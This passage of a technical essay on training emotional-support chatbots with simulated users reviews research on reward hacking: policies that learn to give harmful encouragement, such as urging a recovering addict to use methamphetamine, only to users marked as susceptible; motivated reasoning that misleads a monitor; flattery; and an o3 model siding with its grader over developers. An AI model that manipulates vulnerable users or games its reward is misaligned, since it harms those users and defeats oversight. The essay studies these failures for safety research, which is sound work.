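Few real users want a therapy app to approve of theft, so the team mixed susceptible users, who rated harmful encouragement highly, with users who wanted the chatbot to discourage them. The notes on users implied that the susceptible ones were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot and that the others made their own decisions. Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the policy learned to give them harmful encouragement while behaving appropriately with the vast majority of the others. The harm to susceptible users showed little sign of declining as their share shrank.

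Treating the two groups differently earns the policy more reward. If it treated everyone alike, it would do best by discouraging harmful behaviour, because 98% of users rate such responses highly. To earn high ratings from the other 2% as well, it has to tell the two groups apart.

In one comparison, the team gave a policy trained with 10% susceptible users two versions of the same restaurant owner. He has been off methamphetamine for three days but is exhausted and tempted to use it again to get through his shifts. When the notes described him as overly dependent on the chatbot's guidance, the policy told him to take the drug. When they described him as willing to examine how his addiction affected his family, it praised him for three days without the drug and suggested exercise or meditation.

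A critic objected that the policy could read directly in the notes which users were gullible. Micah Carroll, one of the study's two lead authors, replied online as micahcarroll. He agreed that this was a poor design choice but argued that it had probably made the exploit harder to learn, because a safety-trained model starts out more careful with someone described as gullible.

In further experiments in the study's appendix, half the users were susceptible and the team changed the cue that distinguished them from the others. In one, the only difference in the notes was a favourite colour, red for susceptible users and blue for the others. The policy learned to exploit users who liked red faster than it had learned to exploit users described as gullible. In another, the team removed the notes and made the opening messages hard to tell apart. The policy had difficulty separating the groups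 when it could reply only once, but not when it could reply twice. When the opening messages were identical, 75% of conversations with susceptible users turned harmful, as did 20% of those with the others. A policy that sorts users imperfectly can therefore also harm people who wanted it to talk them out of something.

### Standard tests and written reasoning

Standard tests mostly failed to detect this behavior. The team ran a test of how readily a model produces toxic text and two sycophancy tests, which check whether it changes its quiz answers or its feedback on a piece of work to suit the user's stated opinion. Even policies trained only on susceptible users often scored about the same as before training. There were exceptions, and Carroll later conceded that the paper was wrong to call the increase in sycophancy on the quiz test small for its most harmful models. But the therapy-talk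 policy trained with 2% susceptible users showed no difference from the untrained model. This is unsurprising, because nothing in a quiz question suggests that the person asking is susceptible.

The team also asked a trained policy to write out its reasoning before replying, which it had not done in training. In the restaurant owner's case, the policy wrote that a therapist has a duty to help him feel worthy and hopeful, and concluded that he needed the drug. It also mentioned validating his beliefs so that he would keep coming back. Appeals to the user's well-being were by far the most common justification. In a deliberately extreme test, the notes stated that thousands of doctors were certain the drug would kill the user, and only one of 20 replies advised against it.

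Williams and colleagues call this motivated reasoning, by analogy with people who construct arguments for what they are already inclined to do. In their prompt, they repeatedly pressed the model to explain its motives, which may have shaped its answers. Written reasoning does not always reflect how a model arrived at its reply. Howe and Carroll (2025), in *The Ends Justify the Thoughts*, later found that motivated reasoning also increased during training on other tasks. Reading this reasoning sometimes led a small monitoring model to approve replies that it had flagged when it saw only the final answer.

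### Safety data and filtering

Williams and colleagues tried two remedies. One was to mix examples from existing safety datasets into every round of training. This did little to reduce harm in therapy-talk, even when those examples made up to 75% of the data. It did improve the policy's scores on the sycophancy and toxicity tests, so a developer who relied on those tests would have concluded that the remedy had worked.

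The other remedy was to have GPT-4o-mini filter out conversations it judged harmful before the policy was trained on them. The team tried giving the filter a short instruction, a long list of principles and a five-point scale of harm, and in one version they used the removed conversations as examples of what to avoid. Filtering often reduced harm, but no version was clearly the best. In booking-assistance, the policy stopped lying about failed bookings but began casting doubt on whether the user should book at all, and the filter often missed this new behavior.

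In therapy-talk, the filter recognised most of the harmful replies, yet the policy still learned to write them, even though it had trained only on borderline conversations that the filter classified as harmless. This is probably because the more permissive of these conversations still earned higher ratings. For example, "it's your money, after all" might pass the filter and earn a 6, while "shall we look at your budget?" earns a 4. The policy would then learn to be more permissive, and may start writing replies that the filter would have removed. Filtering RLVER's conversations would have the same weakness, because it would not change which of the remaining replies the simulated users prefer.

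### From ratings to mood scores

The wish in therapy-talk's rating prompt works much like a hidden intention in RLVER. RLVER's users who want to hear that they are not at fault resemble therapy-talk's users who want approval for overspending, and those who want a critical analysis resemble the users who want the chatbot to discourage them. The stakes are usually lower in RLVER, where a typical user is upset about something like a dismissed idea at work.

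Sorting users could be less rewarding with RLVER's mood score than with a therapy-talk rating. The rating is given from scratch for a single reply and determines the whole reward, whereas the mood score is a running total tied to a script, and one reckless reply can add at most ten points to it. But sorting could also be easier in RLVER, because its conversations have several turns and the policy can try mild flattery early on, then adjust to the simulated user's response. Williams and colleagues tried conversations of up to ten turns, but training became unstable, and they saw no significant increase in harm over conversations of one or two turns.

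RLVER's policy receives no notes on the user, so it would have to find its cues in the messages. A simple case shows how strong such a cue must be. Suppose the policy is choosing between telling a user that they are blameless and only validating their feelings. As in Tom's case, a user who wants to hear that they are not at fault responds with +8 to agreement and +3 to validation. Suppose that a user who wants self-reflection or a critical analysis responds with −5 to agreement and +3 to validation. If $q$ is the probability that the user wants to hear that they are not at fault, agreement has the higher expected score when

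$$8q - 5(1-q) > 3, \qquad \text{that is, when } q > \tfrac{8}{13} \approx 0.62.$$

RLVER's training set has 66 users who want to hear that they are not at fault and 132 who want self-reflection or a critical analysis. Among these users, $q$ starts at one third, and a policy without any cue does better by sticking to validation. Agreement becomes the better choice once the user writes something more than 3.2 times as common among the 66 as among the 132. "I just need someone on my side" could easily be such a phrase.

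Treating people differently is often good support, and RLVER is meant to teach a policy to infer what each person needs. It becomes an exploit when the policy withholds something useful from only the users who reward it for doing so. RLVER's simulated users differ in traits such as suspicion and anxiety, so a policy could learn to be candid with suspicious users, who see through flattery, while telling anxious ones that everything will be fine. Variety among the simulated users does not prevent this, because a policy can learn a different exploit for each type. Wang and colleagues do not report how their policies' candour varied with the user's traits, so this exploit is plausible in RLVER but not documented.

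### Later evidence

In the closest follow-up, *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026) trained 11 models with up to 14 billion parameters using GRPO, one of RLVER's two algorithms. They adapted three of the four settings and made half the users susceptible. To measure targeting, they compared the harmfulness of each policy's replies to susceptible users and to other users.

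In therapy-talk, larger models targeted susceptible users less, with a rank correlation of −0.84 between size and targeting. Many of the highest-rated replies were harmless, so a policy can sometimes please even these users safely. In action-advice and political-questions, however, larger models targeted susceptible users more, with correlations of 0.81 and 0.72. Eshuijs and colleagues traced the reversal to features of the settings, including the chatbot's role and whether the cue about the user was explicit. The therapy-talk policy acts as a therapist and reads a description of the user's traits. In the other two settings, the policy is a general assistant and has to infer those traits from the user's writing. RLVER's policy acts as a friend and also has to infer what the user wants, so its setting may be more like the two where larger models did worse.

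Eshuijs and colleagues also argue that GRPO offers some protection, because it can reinforce only replies that the model already produces fairly consistently, whereas the earlier KTO method could pick out a rare harmful reply from a large pool. But this protection can fail. One four-billion-parameter model showed no increase in targeting during the first half of training, but its targeting then rose sharply and passed that of two smaller models, so a test at the halfway point would have missed the problem.

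Recent models can also adapt to a person's weaknesses without any training on approval. In *The Customer Never Sees the Goal*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models a hidden instruction to steer customers towards a particular option. They wrote the customers' messages in pairs that differed by one sentence, such as "Money is extremely tight for me right now" or "Money is not an issue for me right now." Twelve of the models used customers' distress or financial strain to steer them. Among the nine open models, an explicit sales goal raised the rate of this exploitation by 10.4 percentage points more for customers who were short of money than for those who were not, and by 6.7 points more for anxious customers than for calm ones. The instruction caused this behaviour, so the result does not show that a mood reward would do the same. But the paired messages would be a good test of an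 RLVER policy, which should not become less honest because a user says they are anxious.

Evidence from real users is more limited. Williams and colleagues did not test their policies on people, which would have been expensive and ethically difficult. They cited another team's study of human annotators as indirect support, but Carroll has since asked, in a co-written post, whether that study's evidence is valid.

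In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a chatbot at Meta partly on a prediction of which replies real users would give a heart-shaped "Love" reaction. In a live test, the most strongly trained version received 28% more of these reactions than the baseline, with the largest gains in role-play, relationship support and companionship. Its helpfulness score fell by 16%, and it began to end conversations unnecessarily, because users often leave a heart when they say goodbye. The share of replies containing "bye" rose from 0.72% to 2.8%. The chatbot had learned to exploit real people's approval, but the team did not test whether it treated some users differently from others.

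A policy that learns to sort simulated users by susceptibility may misjudge real ones. In *PRISM-X* (2026), simulated users were highly sycophantic from their first response to the model and grew more so, while people's sycophancy rose only gently. The simulated users also sought a relationship with the model to about the same degree regardless of how it replied. A policy trained on such users could learn to recognise susceptibility by signs that vulnerable people rarely show.

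## How PPO, GRPO and turn-level credit change what is learned

Eshuijs and colleagues argued that GRPO offers some protection against exploits because it reinforces only replies that a model already produces fairly consistently. If they are right, two policies trained with the same simulated users and mood scores could learn different habits because their algorithms turn scores into updates differently.

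### Two ways to judge a conversation

Both PPO and GRPO give each reply an advantage, a number that is positive if things went better than expected and negative if they went worse. In its simplest form, PPO's advantage for the reply at turn $t$ is

$$A_t = r - V(h_t),$$

where $r$ is the final reward, $h_t$ is the conversation up to that point, and $V(h_t)$ is an estimate of the reward the policy will earn from there. A second network, the critic, learns to make this estimate during training. If the critic expects 0.60 before a reply and the conversation ends at 0.71, the reply's advantage is +0.11.

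PPO then adjusts the weights $\theta$ to increase

$$L(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\big[\min\big(\rho_i A_t,\ \operatorname{clip}(\rho_i, 1-\epsilon, 1+\epsilon)\,A_t\big)\big], \qquad \rho_i = \frac{\pi_\theta(w_i \mid c_i)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(w_i \mid c_i)}.$$

Here $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the tokens in the batch, $w_i$ is one token of a reply, and $c_i$ is everything before it. The ratio $\rho_i$ is the token's probability under the new weights, $\pi_\theta$, divided by its probability when the reply was generated, $\pi_{\text{old}}$. The clip function limits this ratio to between $1-\epsilon$ and $1+\epsilon$. With the common setting $\epsilon = 0.2$, if a token had a probability of 10% in a successful reply, raising it above 12% does not improve the objective further. In an unsuccessful reply, lowering it below 8% does not either. The next batch starts from the new probabilities, so clipping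 slows the growth of an exploit but does not limit how frequent it can become over many batches.

GRPO uses the same clipped objective but has no critic. It samples several rollouts from one scenario and gives rollout $k$ the advantage

$$A^{(k)} = \frac{r^{(k)} - \mu}{\sigma},$$

where $r^{(k)}$ is the rollout's reward and $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in the group. Every reply in the rollout gets the same advantage. The comparison within a scenario is useful because a user who is easy to please raises all four scores and so gives none of the rollouts an edge.

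Dividing by $\sigma$ has a less welcome effect, which two groups of invented final moods illustrate.

| Rollout | Group early in training | Group near the ceiling | Advantage in both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.92 | −1.18 |
| 2 | 0.40 | 0.94 | −0.39 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.95 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.90 | 0.99 | +1.57 |

The best and worst rollouts differ by 70 mood points in the first group and by seven in the second. Seventy points is roughly the difference between a user who is close to walking out and one who leaves cheerful. If the simulator gives a few extra points for a term of endearment, those points could decide the ranking in the second group, and GRPO would reinforce the endearment as strongly as it reinforced the much better conversation in the first.

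The effect is greatest when most rollouts reach the maximum. If three rollouts end at 1.00 and the fourth at 0.98, the fourth gets an advantage of −1.73, the lowest possible in a group of four. The simulator could easily produce a difference of 0.02 by scoring the same conversation twice. A consistent preference for endearments would matter more than this noise, because it would not cancel out over many groups.

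This problem affects PPO less. If the critic predicts 0.95 and the conversation ends at 0.99, the advantage is 0.04, a tenth of what it would be if the critic predicted 0.50 and the conversation ended at 0.90. Many PPO implementations also rescale advantages, but they do so across the whole batch, so conversations near the maximum score have little effect on the update as long as others in the batch still go badly.

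A simple remedy is to set a minimum for $\sigma$. In *EIBench*, Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained chatbots on simulated users with a version of GRPO that has such a floor. On their test, 0 means the user ends in the same state as at the start, +100 means a realistic success and −100 a clear breakdown. An eight-billion-parameter Qwen model scored +22.4 after training with the floor and +14.4 after training without it. They saw near-tied scores over-amplified at some training steps in two of their four types of scene. Their floor would equal 0.05 on RLVER's reward scale, which would cut the highest advantage in the near-ceiling group from +1.57 to +0.80.

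Wang and colleagues list no floor among RLVER's training settings. By the end of training, the GRPO policy that reasoned before replying brought the simulated user to the maximum mood in 34% of test conversations, so groups with scores near the maximum were probably common. Small quirks of the simulator could plausibly have shaped the later updates, but nobody has examined the groups to find out.

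### RLVER's four combinations

Wang and colleagues trained one policy for each combination of algorithm and format. The success column gives the share of emotional-support conversations that ended with the mood at its maximum, and the failure column gives the share that ended with the mood below 10.

| Algorithm | Format | Score | Success | Failure | Small-talk score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | – | 13.3 | 2% | 76% | 37.8 |
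| PPO | Direct reply | 61.7 | 24% | 23% | 53.4 |
| PPO | Think-then-say | 79.2 | 42% | 9% | 62.1 |
| GRPO | Direct reply | 68.3 | 26% | 10% | 49.2 |
| GRPO | Think-then-say | 72.0 | 34% | 10% | 53.0 |

The team concludes that GRPO is more stable and that PPO can reach higher peaks. On emotional support, the two algorithms score about the same when averaged over the two formats, 70.5 for PPO and 70.2 for GRPO. They differ mainly in how much they gain from private reasoning, which added 17.5 points with PPO but only 3.7 with GRPO. On small talk, PPO did better in both formats.

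The evidence for GRPO's stability comes largely from learning curves on 30 of the test scenarios. The PPO policy without reasoning scored 56.7 after what Wang and colleagues call a "catastrophic collapse", while the PPO policy with reasoning scored 79.7. Even so, 56.7 is more than four times the untrained model's score on the full test. The policies without reasoning also tended to use key supportive strategies less often late in training.

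On other measures, GRPO was less steady than PPO. With reasoning, its use of praise and deep empathy fluctuated more. Its replies moved towards empathy faster at first, but the shift levelled off and partly reversed after step 120. The team attributes the plateau to GRPO's lack of a penalty for departing from an earlier version of the policy, and contrasts this with PPO's limit on each update. That contrast is incomplete because standard GRPO clips its updates in the same way.

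PPO also reached higher peaks than GRPO when a language model rated particular skills from 1 to 5. With reasoning, PPO scored 3.44 for insight into the user's core needs and 3.56 for depth of empathy, while GRPO scored 3.02 and 3.10. Without reasoning, PPO scored 3.77 for practical suggestions, compared with 3.53 for GRPO.

The paper gives three different scores for the GRPO policy with reasoning: 72.0 in the main results, 77.7 in the analysis of style, and 83.8 on the learning curve. The paper describes the 83.8 as a peak and measures it on only 30 scenarios, so it may reflect a favourable moment in training. It does not explain the 77.7. PPO scores 79.2, 79.2 and 79.7 in the same three places, so it leads GRPO by 7.2 points in the main results but trails by 4.1 on the learning curve.

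Even the 7.2-point lead could be due to the choice of test conversations. The shares of successes and failures suggest that individual scores have a standard deviation of about 29 points. With 100 conversations for each policy, a rough 95% confidence interval for PPO's lead runs from −1 to 15 points. Using the same scenarios for both policies may narrow this interval somewhat.

The interval also leaves out differences between training runs. Wang and colleagues report no repeat runs, so the collapse of PPO without reasoning could be typical of that setting or due to chance. GRPO also used four rollouts per scenario, while PPO used one. If the batch size of 32 counts scenarios, each GRPO update drew on 128 conversations and each PPO update on 32, which could explain GRPO's faster start. A fairer comparison would equalise the total number of conversations and repeat each setting several times.

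None of these measures shows which algorithm learns more exploits, because Wang and colleagues did not compare the algorithms on flattery or unwarranted agreement.

### Credit for individual replies

In the invented conversation with the employee whose boss had criticised their idea, the mood score rose from 40 to 71 over eight replies, although one reply, a list of tips, lowered it by six points. If the other rollouts in the group ended with lower scores, GRPO would reinforce all eight replies, including the tips. Over many rollouts, the policy could still learn that tips tend to accompany lower scores, but only slowly. PPO's critic can in principle distinguish good replies from bad ones, because its estimate should fall after a bad one, but it must first learn to estimate accurately.

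Rewarding whole conversations also helps traits that merely accompany success, such as the stock phrases described earlier. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) analyses this with the Price equation, which biologists use to describe how traits spread through a population:

$$\Delta \bar{z} = \operatorname{Cov}(w, z) + \mathbb{E}[w\,\Delta z].$$

For a language model, $z$ measures how strongly a reply shows some trait, $\bar{z}$ is the average of $z$, and $w$ is the factor by which an update multiplies the reply's probability. The first term measures selection. The trait becomes more common if the update favours replies that show it, whether or not the trait helped those replies succeed. The second term covers changes in how the model represents the same reply.

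The experiment used GRPO to train a model on school math problems and tracked features of its internal activity. In one version, the researchers kept the model's representations of any given reply fixed, so features could change only through selection among replies. A feature's initial correlation with reward was associated with whether it became more or less common over 20 steps, though the size and course of the change varied.

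Zhu and colleagues reduce this problem by giving each reply its own credit. In their system, a simulated user has two states, negative emotion and relationship with the chatbot, both of which it updates after every reply. The final states determine the outcome reward. The team calculates the ordinary GRPO advantage $A$ from this reward, then adds a term for each turn:

$$A_t = A + \alpha\,(p_t - \bar{p}).$$

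Here $p_t$ is the improvement in the user's state at turn $t$, $\bar{p}$ is the average improvement over the conversation, and $\alpha = 15$ sets the weight of the turn-level term. Subtracting the average makes the added terms sum to zero, so they redistribute credit among the replies without changing the conversation's total.

The eight-billion-parameter Qwen model scored −22.4 before training, −4.9 after training on final outcomes alone, and +22.4 after training with turn-level credit. When the team added $\alpha p_t$ without subtracting the average, the model scored +10.0, and the training curve began to fall soon after the reward became positive.

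Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *MICA*, try to credit both the immediate and the delayed effects of a reply. The work comes from NatureSelect, the company behind Echo-N1. A judge, separate from the simulated user, tracks how far the user is from having their needs met on three dimensions: being understood, being comforted and being actively helped. If the remaining needs are $x_t$, $y_t$ and $z_t$, the distance and the reward for turn $t$ are

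$$\phi_t = \sqrt{x_t^2 + y_t^2 + z_t^2}, \qquad r_t = \phi_{t-1} - \phi_t.$$

A reply earns a positive reward by reducing the distance. Its delayed effect is the return

$$R_t = \sum_{i=t}^{T} \gamma^{\,i-t} r_i,$$

which adds up the rewards from turn $t$ to the end, with $\gamma = 0.95$ reducing the weight of later ones. MICA normalises the return against other rollouts at the same turn, because returns vary systematically with the stage of the conversation. It normalises the immediate reward across all turns in the group, and averages the two results to get the advantage.

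The next table compares training on whole conversations with training on individual turns. EIBench and MICA use different tests and scales, so only scores in the same row are comparable.

| Study and model | Untrained | GRPO on whole conversations | With turn-level credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| EIBench, Qwen3-8B | −22.4 | −4.9 | +22.4 |
| MICA, Qwen2.5-7B | 15.7 | 28.2 | 58.2 |
| MICA, Qwen3-8B | 13.3 | 33.7 | 41.5 |
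| MICA, Qwen3-14B | 53.5 | 56.8 | 68.4 |
| MICA, Qwen3-32B | 68.9 | 73.6 | 84.2 |

MICA's GRPO baseline used the same turn-by-turn rewards as MICA but added them into one total, so the two methods had the same information about each conversation and differed in how they assigned credit. The Qwen2.5-7B model is also the one that RLVER started from. The MICA scores are averages over three random seeds, with standard deviations of at most 1.8 points, so the gains are unlikely to be due to chance. Replacing the judge used in training with either of two others changed a model's average score by no more than 2.7 points.

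The Qwen2.5-7B model's score, however, rose only from 54.5 to 55.8 on a test of emotional reasoning without a simulated conversation. Turn-level credit evidently makes a policy much better at raising the score it trains on. If that score rewards flattery, turn-level credit should also help the policy learn flattery sooner.

### Quick relief and useful discomfort

Turn-level credit could also change which replies a policy learns to give. The risk is clearest if the reward for each turn is the user's current mood, an option Wang and colleagues mention. In an eight-turn conversation, a lasting ten-point rise in mood would add 80 points to the total reward if it came at the first turn, but only ten if it came at the last. Training would therefore strongly favor cheering users up at once and leaving any difficult subject until the end.

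Rewarding the change in mood avoids this, because the changes add up to the final mood minus the starting mood, whenever they occur. But EIBench and MICA also give extra weight to a reply's immediate effect. Suppose two three-turn conversations start from the same mood. In one, the policy gently points out the employee's mistake, which lowers the mood by four points, and each of the next two replies raises it by ten. In the other, the policy says the boss was entirely wrong, which raises the mood by six, and the next two replies leave it unchanged. The candid conversation ends ten points higher. Applying each method's formula to this single mood score gives the first reply in each conversation the following advantages.

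| Method | Candid first reply | Flattering first reply |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO on the final score | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| EIBench's turn-level credit | −0.40 | −0.40 |
| MICA | −0.22 | −0.28 |

Training on the final score favours candour here, while the other two methods reward candour and flattery almost equally. If the initial drop were larger or the recovery smaller, those two methods would favour flattery. The example is invented, and different numbers would give different results, but it shows how a reply can contribute to a better conversation and still lose credit because it lowers the user's mood score at first.

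The MICA paper argues that its combination of rewards avoids short-sighted behaviour. In support of this, MICA scored 58.2 with Qwen2.5-7B, compared with 50.3 for a method that used only immediate rewards, although the two also normalised rewards differently. Counting later rewards therefore seems to help a policy meet the needs that the judge tracks. The experiments did not test whether the policy would risk an uncomfortable reply for a later benefit. MICA also discounts later rewards, so a gain five turns later counts for 77% of its value.

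EIBench comes closer to such a test with its Defense scenes, in which a user presses the chatbot to give way and it has to keep a boundary while staying warm. All 15 existing models tested left the user in a worse state than at the start. Turn-level credit raised the small Qwen model's score in these scenes from −21.4 to +0.2, while training on outcomes alone raised it only to −16.0. This counts against the idea that turn-level credit makes difficult conversations impossible to learn. But the score covers only the user's emotion and relationship with the chatbot, so the improvement could reflect either a kinder refusal or a greater readiness to give way. EIBench includes human comparisons of the 15 existing models but reports none for the trained ones.

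Some of the trained model's gain depended on its simulator. When DeepSeek-V4-Pro replaced Qwen3-Max as the simulated user, the average fell from +22.4 to +16.6. The drop was larger in scenes that called for comfort (9.1 points) or building rapport (8.2) than in those about repairing trust or keeping a boundary. The team suggests that simulators differ more in what they count as warm than in whether they recognise an apology. If so, a policy may pick up one simulator's preferences especially easily in emotional support.

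Like RLVER's final mood score, turn-level credit cannot reflect benefits that appear only after the conversation ends.

### Do varied users prevent exploits?

Wang and colleagues expect varied users to reduce reward hacking. According to the Price equation, selection makes a habit more common if, across the whole mix of users, the updates favour conversations that contain it. Variety should therefore suppress a joke that delights one kind of user and annoys the others, but not praise that pleases some users greatly and the rest slightly, or the targeted exploits seen in the therapy-talk experiments.

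RLVER's simulated users are also less varied than its 500 scenarios suggest, because DeepSeek-V3 plays every character. The scripts vary the characters' circumstances and wishes, but adding another 500 would not correct any bias that DeepSeek-V3 brings to all its roles. If it scores solemn metaphors too highly when playing a nurse, it may well do the same when playing a student.

Another objection is that variety may favour more general exploits. The post *Physics of RL* uses a mathematical toy model to propose that more diverse training makes reward-seeking more likely. A trick that works in one kind of task is practised only there, whereas working out what earns reward can succeed everywhere. In the toy model, even a strategy that is very rare at first can dominate by the end if the training is diverse enough. In RLVER, only 57 of the 500 training users want praise, so a trick that works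 only on them would earn reward in about one conversation in nine, while guessing what the scorer rewards could do so in all of them.

A toy model cannot show how large this effect is in practice. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a formal framework for measuring the training pressures that make a trait more or less common. A developer could use it to check whether the pressure towards flattery rises or falls when the simulated users become more varied but the number of conversations stays fixed. Nobody has published such a comparison for a mood reward.

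The best evidence that training can produce reward-seeking comes from much larger models doing different tasks. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) defines reward-seeking as the degree to which a model represents its grader and bases its behaviour on what it believes the grader rewards. A policy can exploit a mood score without reward-seeking if it flatters users simply because flattery has earned high rewards.

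To measure the difference, the team trained two copies of a model on different sets of invented documents. One set described a grader that rewards finishing the task at all costs and developers who prefer honesty. The other described a grader that rewards honesty and developers who prefer finishing the task at all costs. The team then tested whether each copy would break a promise to finish a coding task. A model that acts only on its developers' preferences should follow them even when the grader rewards the opposite.

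The team applied this test to versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a capabilities-focused training run that included no safety training. A late version broke its promise 87% of the time when it had learned that the grader rewarded finishing the task, and 9% of the time when it had learned that the grader rewarded honesty. For an earlier version, the figures were 40% and 24%. Across 14 coding tests, the tendency to side with the grader over users or developers also rose during training.

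Højmark and colleagues argue that expanding the range of training tasks is not enough to remove this tendency. A model that correctly predicts what each grader rewards scores as well as one that shares its developers' aims, so the reward does not favor the second. This applies directly to RLVER, where the simulated user is also the grader. A policy whose goal is to comfort the user and one whose goal is to please the scorer would get the same reward for the same reply, however many simulated characters were used in training.

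In a small emotional-support chatbot like RLVER's, a learned habit of pleasing people is a more plausible source of exploits than reward-seeking, the deliberate pursuit of the score. Højmark and colleagues note that a model may rely on rules of thumb about user satisfaction in ordinary chat and reason about graders only in tasks that resemble its training environments. RLVER also used a much smaller model and only 500 scenarios. The effect that Højmark and colleagues report may not be general even in verifiable tasks. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to reproduce it in Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find it.

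## What changes when the model reasons before it replies

Two of RLVER's four policies write out their reasoning before every reply. If that text reflected how a policy selects its replies, it could help show whether the policy selects them to comfort the user or to raise the mood score. Writing out the reasoning also changes which replies the policy learns to give, and probably which exploits it learns.

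### The two templates

RLVER's think-then-say template instructs the policy to first consider how to reply and what to say, think about "emotionally intelligent reply strategies", and put this reasoning in tags. Wang and colleagues give zero reward to any output without the tags, the same reward as for driving the simulated user's mood to 0. The control template leaves out the reasoning step and adds the requests for brevity and colloquial language described earlier.

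The comparison therefore changes both reasoning and style. A policy told to be brief has less room to describe a user's feelings, whether or not it has understood them. Using the same style instructions in both templates would have isolated the effect of reasoning. The main results also include only one score for the untrained model, rather than one per template, so it is unclear how much of the difference existed before training.

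The format rule checks the tags and ignores what is between them, so empty or irrelevant reasoning would pass. Training still shapes the reasoning, though. If $c$ is the reasoning and $y$ the reply that follows a conversation $h$, the probability of producing both is

$$\pi_\theta(c, y \mid h) = \pi_\theta(c \mid h)\,\pi_\theta(y \mid h, c),$$

and a simple update with advantage $A$ moves the weights in the direction

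$$A\,\big[\nabla \log \pi_\theta(c \mid h) + \nabla \log \pi_\theta(y \mid h, c)\big].$$

A positive advantage makes both the reasoning and the reply more likely. If the policy tends to write "they need affirmation" before it praises a user, and praise raises the mood score, the policy will write that thought more often, including about users who need something else.

Another emotional-support system, *PEER* (2025), uses a reward model to score the reasoning directly, as well as the reply. In its reasoning, the policy analyses the conversation so far, infers the person's emotional state and chooses a strategy. Scoring these steps should discourage empty reasoning, but the policy could also learn to write whatever reasoning the reward model scores highly.

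### Insight, empathy and practical suggestions

When a language model rated the policies' skills, the PPO policy with reasoning stood out for insight and empathy, while the one without it did better at practical suggestions. Wang and colleagues think that reasoning helps a policy infer what lies behind a user's words, and that a policy without it compensates by offering concrete help.

Under the scoring guide for these ratings, a reply earns 3 out of 5 for empathy if it connects a feeling to the event that caused it, and 4 if it names a deeper feeling that the user has not stated. The guide's example is a "sense of worth being eroded" behind someone's disappointment. The judge reads the dialogue without the user's script, so it cannot check whether the inference is right. A policy that told every disappointed person that their sense of worth was being eroded could score high on empathy.

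The scoring guide for practical suggestions is also broad. A gentle invitation to make a cup of tea can earn 4 points, so the judge may have counted the offer to "grab a bite later" as practical help. Wang and colleagues conclude that policies without reasoning favour action, yet advice remained rare in all four runs. Both could be true if the policies without reasoning seldom gave advice but gave it well.

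Policies without reasoning settled into stock reassurances such as "You're not alone". These suit almost any sad message, so a policy can use them before it has worked out what is wrong. Reasoning may help by making the policy describe the situation first. But the control template's request for brief, everyday language also favours stock phrases, and the team does not report how often each policy used them. The policy with reasoning uses almost the same phrase in the published conversation, telling the user "You are not alone in this".

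Reasoning alone is unlikely to prevent such repetition. *PEER* reports that reinforcement learning can amplify repetitive responses. Although its policy already reasoned in steps, *PEER* also rewrote the training conversations to reflect different personalities and gave repetitive outputs less weight.

### The same user with and without reasoning

Wang and colleagues published two conversations that start with the same message from the employee whose idea was received coolly and who wants sincere praise.

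The policy without reasoning keeps offering plans and doesn't praise the idea until its fifth reply. Its fourth reply mentions "that validation" but says they should improve the material first. The policy had evidently detected that the employee wanted encouragement before it gave any, so a failure to detect this does not fully explain the delay.

When the employee asks what to do, the policy with reasoning also offers plans, such as talking to the boss or taking time to rethink. But when the employee admits they still don't feel confident, the policy reasons that "they need affirmation now more than ever" and immediately switches to praise.

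The conversations differ after the first message, so this may not show better judgement. The employee tells the non-reasoning policy that they need "more than just someone to listen" and asks for real help, so a plan is a sensible response. A fairer test would give both policies the same conversation up to the remark about confidence and sample many replies from each.

The policy also guesses when it reasons. At first, the employee says only that the boss and coworkers "were not really buying" the idea and that they feel "kinda bummed out". The policy reasons that the employee feels isolated and anxious, and its reply refers to being "shut down in front of everyone". The employee's next message confirms that the boss cut them off while everyone stared. The policy may have learned that the simulator's stories usually contain a painful conflict, which would make a dramatic guess fairly safe.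 If a real person's colleagues had politely preferred another idea, the same guess could make a small disappointment feel like a humiliation. The published text may contain errors, since the policy's first reply appears inside the reasoning tags.

### Understanding the person or predicting the score

Reasoning could raise the mood score by helping the policy understand the user, or by helping it predict which reply the simulator will score highly. These are hard to tell apart with scripted users, because a user's hidden intention determines both what they want and how the simulator scores the reply. A policy could write "they need affirmation" because it has understood the user, or because writing this has led to high scores before.

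The existing evidence does not settle what changes when the model reasons before it replies. In *Can You Break RLVER?*, S K, Devarajan and colleagues (2026) found that the PPO policy with reasoning detected hidden intentions 47% better than an untrained model of the same size, but was not measurably better at tracking users' emotional states. They caution that this result applies to one family of simulators and is not evidence about internal understanding.

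Reasoning can also help when there is no simulated user to understand, so a gain from reasoning is not in itself evidence of greater empathy. In *Language Models that Think, Chat Better* (2025), researchers trained small models on ordinary chat requests, using a learned model of human preferences as the reward. One was a Qwen2.5 model of the same size as the one used in RLVER. The models that planned before answering consistently did better on chat and creative writing than those trained in the standard way.

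The following tests could separate the two explanations.

| Test | If reasoning improves understanding | If reasoning improves prediction of the score |
|---|---|---|
| The story contains facts against the user | The reasoning takes them into account | The reasoning passes over them unless they affect the score |
| The user says "I just need someone on my side", but the rest of the story points to a different need | The policy responds to the whole story | The policy responds to the familiar phrase |
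| The policy predicts something the score does not depend on, such as how a colleague will react | Reasoning makes the prediction more accurate | Reasoning makes little difference |
| People who know the full story rate the replies | The advantage of reasoning remains | The advantage shrinks |

No one has published these comparisons for RLVER. Even a policy that passed all four tests might flatter people, because understanding what someone wants to hear can help it earn more reward through flattery.

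The earlier example of sorting users shows how. Agreement changes the mood by +8 for the 66 users who want to hear that they are not at fault and by −5 for the 132 who want self-reflection or a critical analysis. Validating feelings earns +3 from everyone. Suppose the policy recognises which kind of user it is talking to with probability $a$, agrees with those who seem to want agreement and validates the others. Its average change in mood is

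$$\tfrac{1}{3}\big[8a + 3(1-a)\big] + \tfrac{2}{3}\big[3a - 5(1-a)\big] = 7a - \tfrac{7}{3},$$

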